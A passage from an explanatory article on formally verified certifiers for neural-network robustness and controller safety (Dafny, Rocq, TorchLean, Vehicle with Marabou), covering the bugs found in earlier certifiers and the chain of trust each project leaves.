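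A larger gap is that the theorem is about a list of equations and limits, and nobody has proved that this list correctly represents the network in the model file or the property the user wrote down.

### A certifier small enough to verify

The Lipschitz check compares a margin with L·ε, so the program for it can be short. Tobler and colleagues therefore verified the whole certifier, so each answer doesn't need a separate proof. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each function must guarantee and an automatic prover checks the code against those guarantees. Murray later used this certifier in his search for false certificates.

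Tobler and colleagues based their design on an unverified certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, in which they found three serious faults. One was in how the certifier calculated each layer's Lipschitz constant. It repeatedly multiplied a vector by the weights and rescaled it to length 1, adding 10^-9 to the length before dividing to avoid division by zero. For a layer whose only weight is 10^-5, the vector's length falls to 10^-10 after one step, so the added amount is ten times the length. The certifier returned a constant of about 9.4 × 10^-6, which is below the true value of 10^-5.

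An attacker can exploit this without changing what the network computes. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next. The certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a distance of 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

The program also mishandled ties. When looking for the strongest competitor, it should have skipped only the winning class, but it skipped every class with the same logit. If all the logits were equal, no competitor remained, and the program certified the output at any distance, even though the input was exactly on a decision boundary.

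The remaining fault came from rounding. With weights around 10^-38, the program computed Lipschitz constants of zero and certified everything. Exact arithmetic would have fixed only this fault. The other two were ordinary programming mistakes, which a pen-and-paper proof of the method's soundness can't rule out.

Dafny's prover checks two main guarantees for the new certifier. The first is that the computed Lipschitz constants are never too small. The second is that if the program certifies an output at distance ε, every input within ε of the one that produced it receives the same class. The proof takes three textbook facts as axioms: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms behind Gram iteration, the method that bounds the spectral norms.

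The program uses exact rational arithmetic, in which Gram iteration would make the fractions longer at every step. The program therefore rescales each matrix, cuts its entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on what it cut off. For square roots, it uses Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x with

(r + x/r)/2.

For x = 2 and a first estimate of 2, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. The estimates approach √2 ≈ 1.414214 from above, so the program can stop at any point and still have a valid upper bound.

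Computing the constants, which is done once per network, took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified only slightly fewer images than the unverified one, by 0.02 percentage points on MNIST and 0.30 points on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee still assumes real arithmetic, because the Dafny function that defines the network operates on real numbers. Murray exploited this by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelling it in the output layer. At least 24 of the 9,549 resulting certificates were false for the float32 program, even though the certifier's code satisfied its specification.

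### A verified theory with unverified code

Murray's later certifier accounts for float32 rounding, and he checked its theory in Rocq, an interactive theorem prover formerly called Coq. The proofs build on LAProof, a library of verified error bounds for floating-point linear algebra. The only axioms he added are standard properties of spectral norms.

However, the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python, written separately from the Rocq proofs. Murray validated it by testing and auditing. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny certifier's outputs exactly on the three image networks, but its rounding calculations can't be checked this way because the Dafny certifier has none. Generating the program directly from the Rocq development would close the gap between the program and the proofs, but Murray leaves that for future work.

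Murray developed both the proofs and the program with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks every step of the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so a sceptical reader only has to examine the definitions, the axioms and the theorem statements. The Python code has no comparable safeguard, and a mistake in it could produce a false certificate even though the theory is correct. The tie bug in the earlier certifier was a mistake of this kind.

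### Bringing the network into a theorem prover

Another approach is to define the network itself inside a theorem prover. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this in Lean, which is both a theorem prover and a programming language. It represents a network as a graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning. The same graph can run on real numbers, intervals or a bit-by-bit model of float32. *TorchLean* proves that, when the result is finite, the float32 model's basic operations return the exact result correctly rounded to float32.

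A fast outside solver can search for bounds, which Lean then checks against the graph. On 30 MNIST queries, Lean's own linear bounds proved six properties and interval arithmetic proved none. An outside solver's bounds were tight enough to prove 13, but George and colleagues count these as verified only after Lean checks the exported bounds.

Even the six proofs depend on some unverified arithmetic. To save time, Lean replayed the bounds with the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel (the small core that checks proofs) can't reason about. The bit-by-bit float32 model avoids this problem, but one stage of a search for a safe controller took 1,212 seconds with it, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. The proofs also don't cover GPU kernels, so it's still an assumption that these match the graph.

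Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues argue in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that putting realistic networks into a theorem prover is impractical. PyTorch's format has about 3,500 operators, while the earlier attempts they cite supported only three. TorchLean supports many more than three, but its verification results are for small networks, so they don't yet refute the argument.

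Daggitt and colleagues keep the weights outside and bring in only the specification. The user writes a property once in a language called Vehicle, whose compiler turns it into both a query for Marabou and a definition for the theorem prover. In their main example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The theorem prover shows that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives, if its controller f satisfies

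|f(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25,

where s is the current sensor reading and s′ the previous one. Marabou then verifies this inequality for the actual network, and the two results together prove that the car is safe under the model. Daggitt and colleagues completed the theorem prover's part in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra. In Rocq, they also proved the safety of a medical device whose model changes continuously instead of in steps.

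The theorem prover receives only Marabou's verdict, not its proof. Vehicle saves the verdict with a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file. When the theorem prover needs the verdict, Vehicle checks that the file's hash is unchanged instead of running Marabou again. This works in Rocq and Agda but not yet in the other two provers. If Marabou's verdict is wrong, the theorem about the car depends on a false premise.

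### The chain of trust

A guarantee about a deployed network depends on every step from the specification to the hardware. The specification must express what people want, and the model file must contain the network that the verifier analyses. The verifier must reach the right answer, or a checker must catch its mistakes. A compiler must translate the checker's code correctly, and the hardware must run the network with the arithmetic that the proof assumes.

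| Project | What it covers | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | Verifier; checker, except for the rules that tighten limits | Specification, translation of the model file, compiler, hardware |
| Dafny certifier by Tobler and colleagues | Verifier, which needs no separate checker | Choice of specification, model file, compiler, hardware, three axioms |
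| Murray's certifier | Theory behind the verifier, including rounding on standard hardware | Choice of specification, model file, the Python code and its interpreter, norm axioms |
| TorchLean | Meaning of the imported network; outside verifiers; part of the checker | Choice of specification, import of the model file, runtime arithmetic, compiler, GPU kernels |
| Vehicle | Consistency between the network's specification and the system's; identity of the model file | Marabou, the Vehicle compiler, hardware |

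No theorem prover can show that a specification matches what people want. Vehicle helps by connecting a technical inequality about a controller to the requirement that the car stays on the road, which anyone can understand. The result still depends on the assumed limits on wind and sensor error.

None of the five projects proves that the compiler or interpreter that runs its checker is correct. Daggitt and colleagues accept this risk for Vehicle because its language is much simpler than a full theorem prover's logic, which makes a mistranslation less likely.

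The Imandra and Dafny programs calculate with whole numbers and fractions, so rounding and the order of additions don't affect them. The network usually runs in floating point, possibly on a different machine, so hardware can affect its output. Murray tested whether his single-threaded CPU program followed the rounding rules that his theorems assume, but each new platform would need its own test.

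Some of these projects could be combined. Vehicle relies on Marabou's verdict, while the Imandra checker can check Marabou's proof but starts from a list of equations. Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect the checker to Vehicle through a compiler that is proved correct. A theorem about the car would then depend on a checked proof instead of Marabou's unchecked verdict, but it would still be about the network in real arithmetic. Murray's rounding bounds could help extend such a theorem to float32, although his program currently applies them only to the Lipschitz check.
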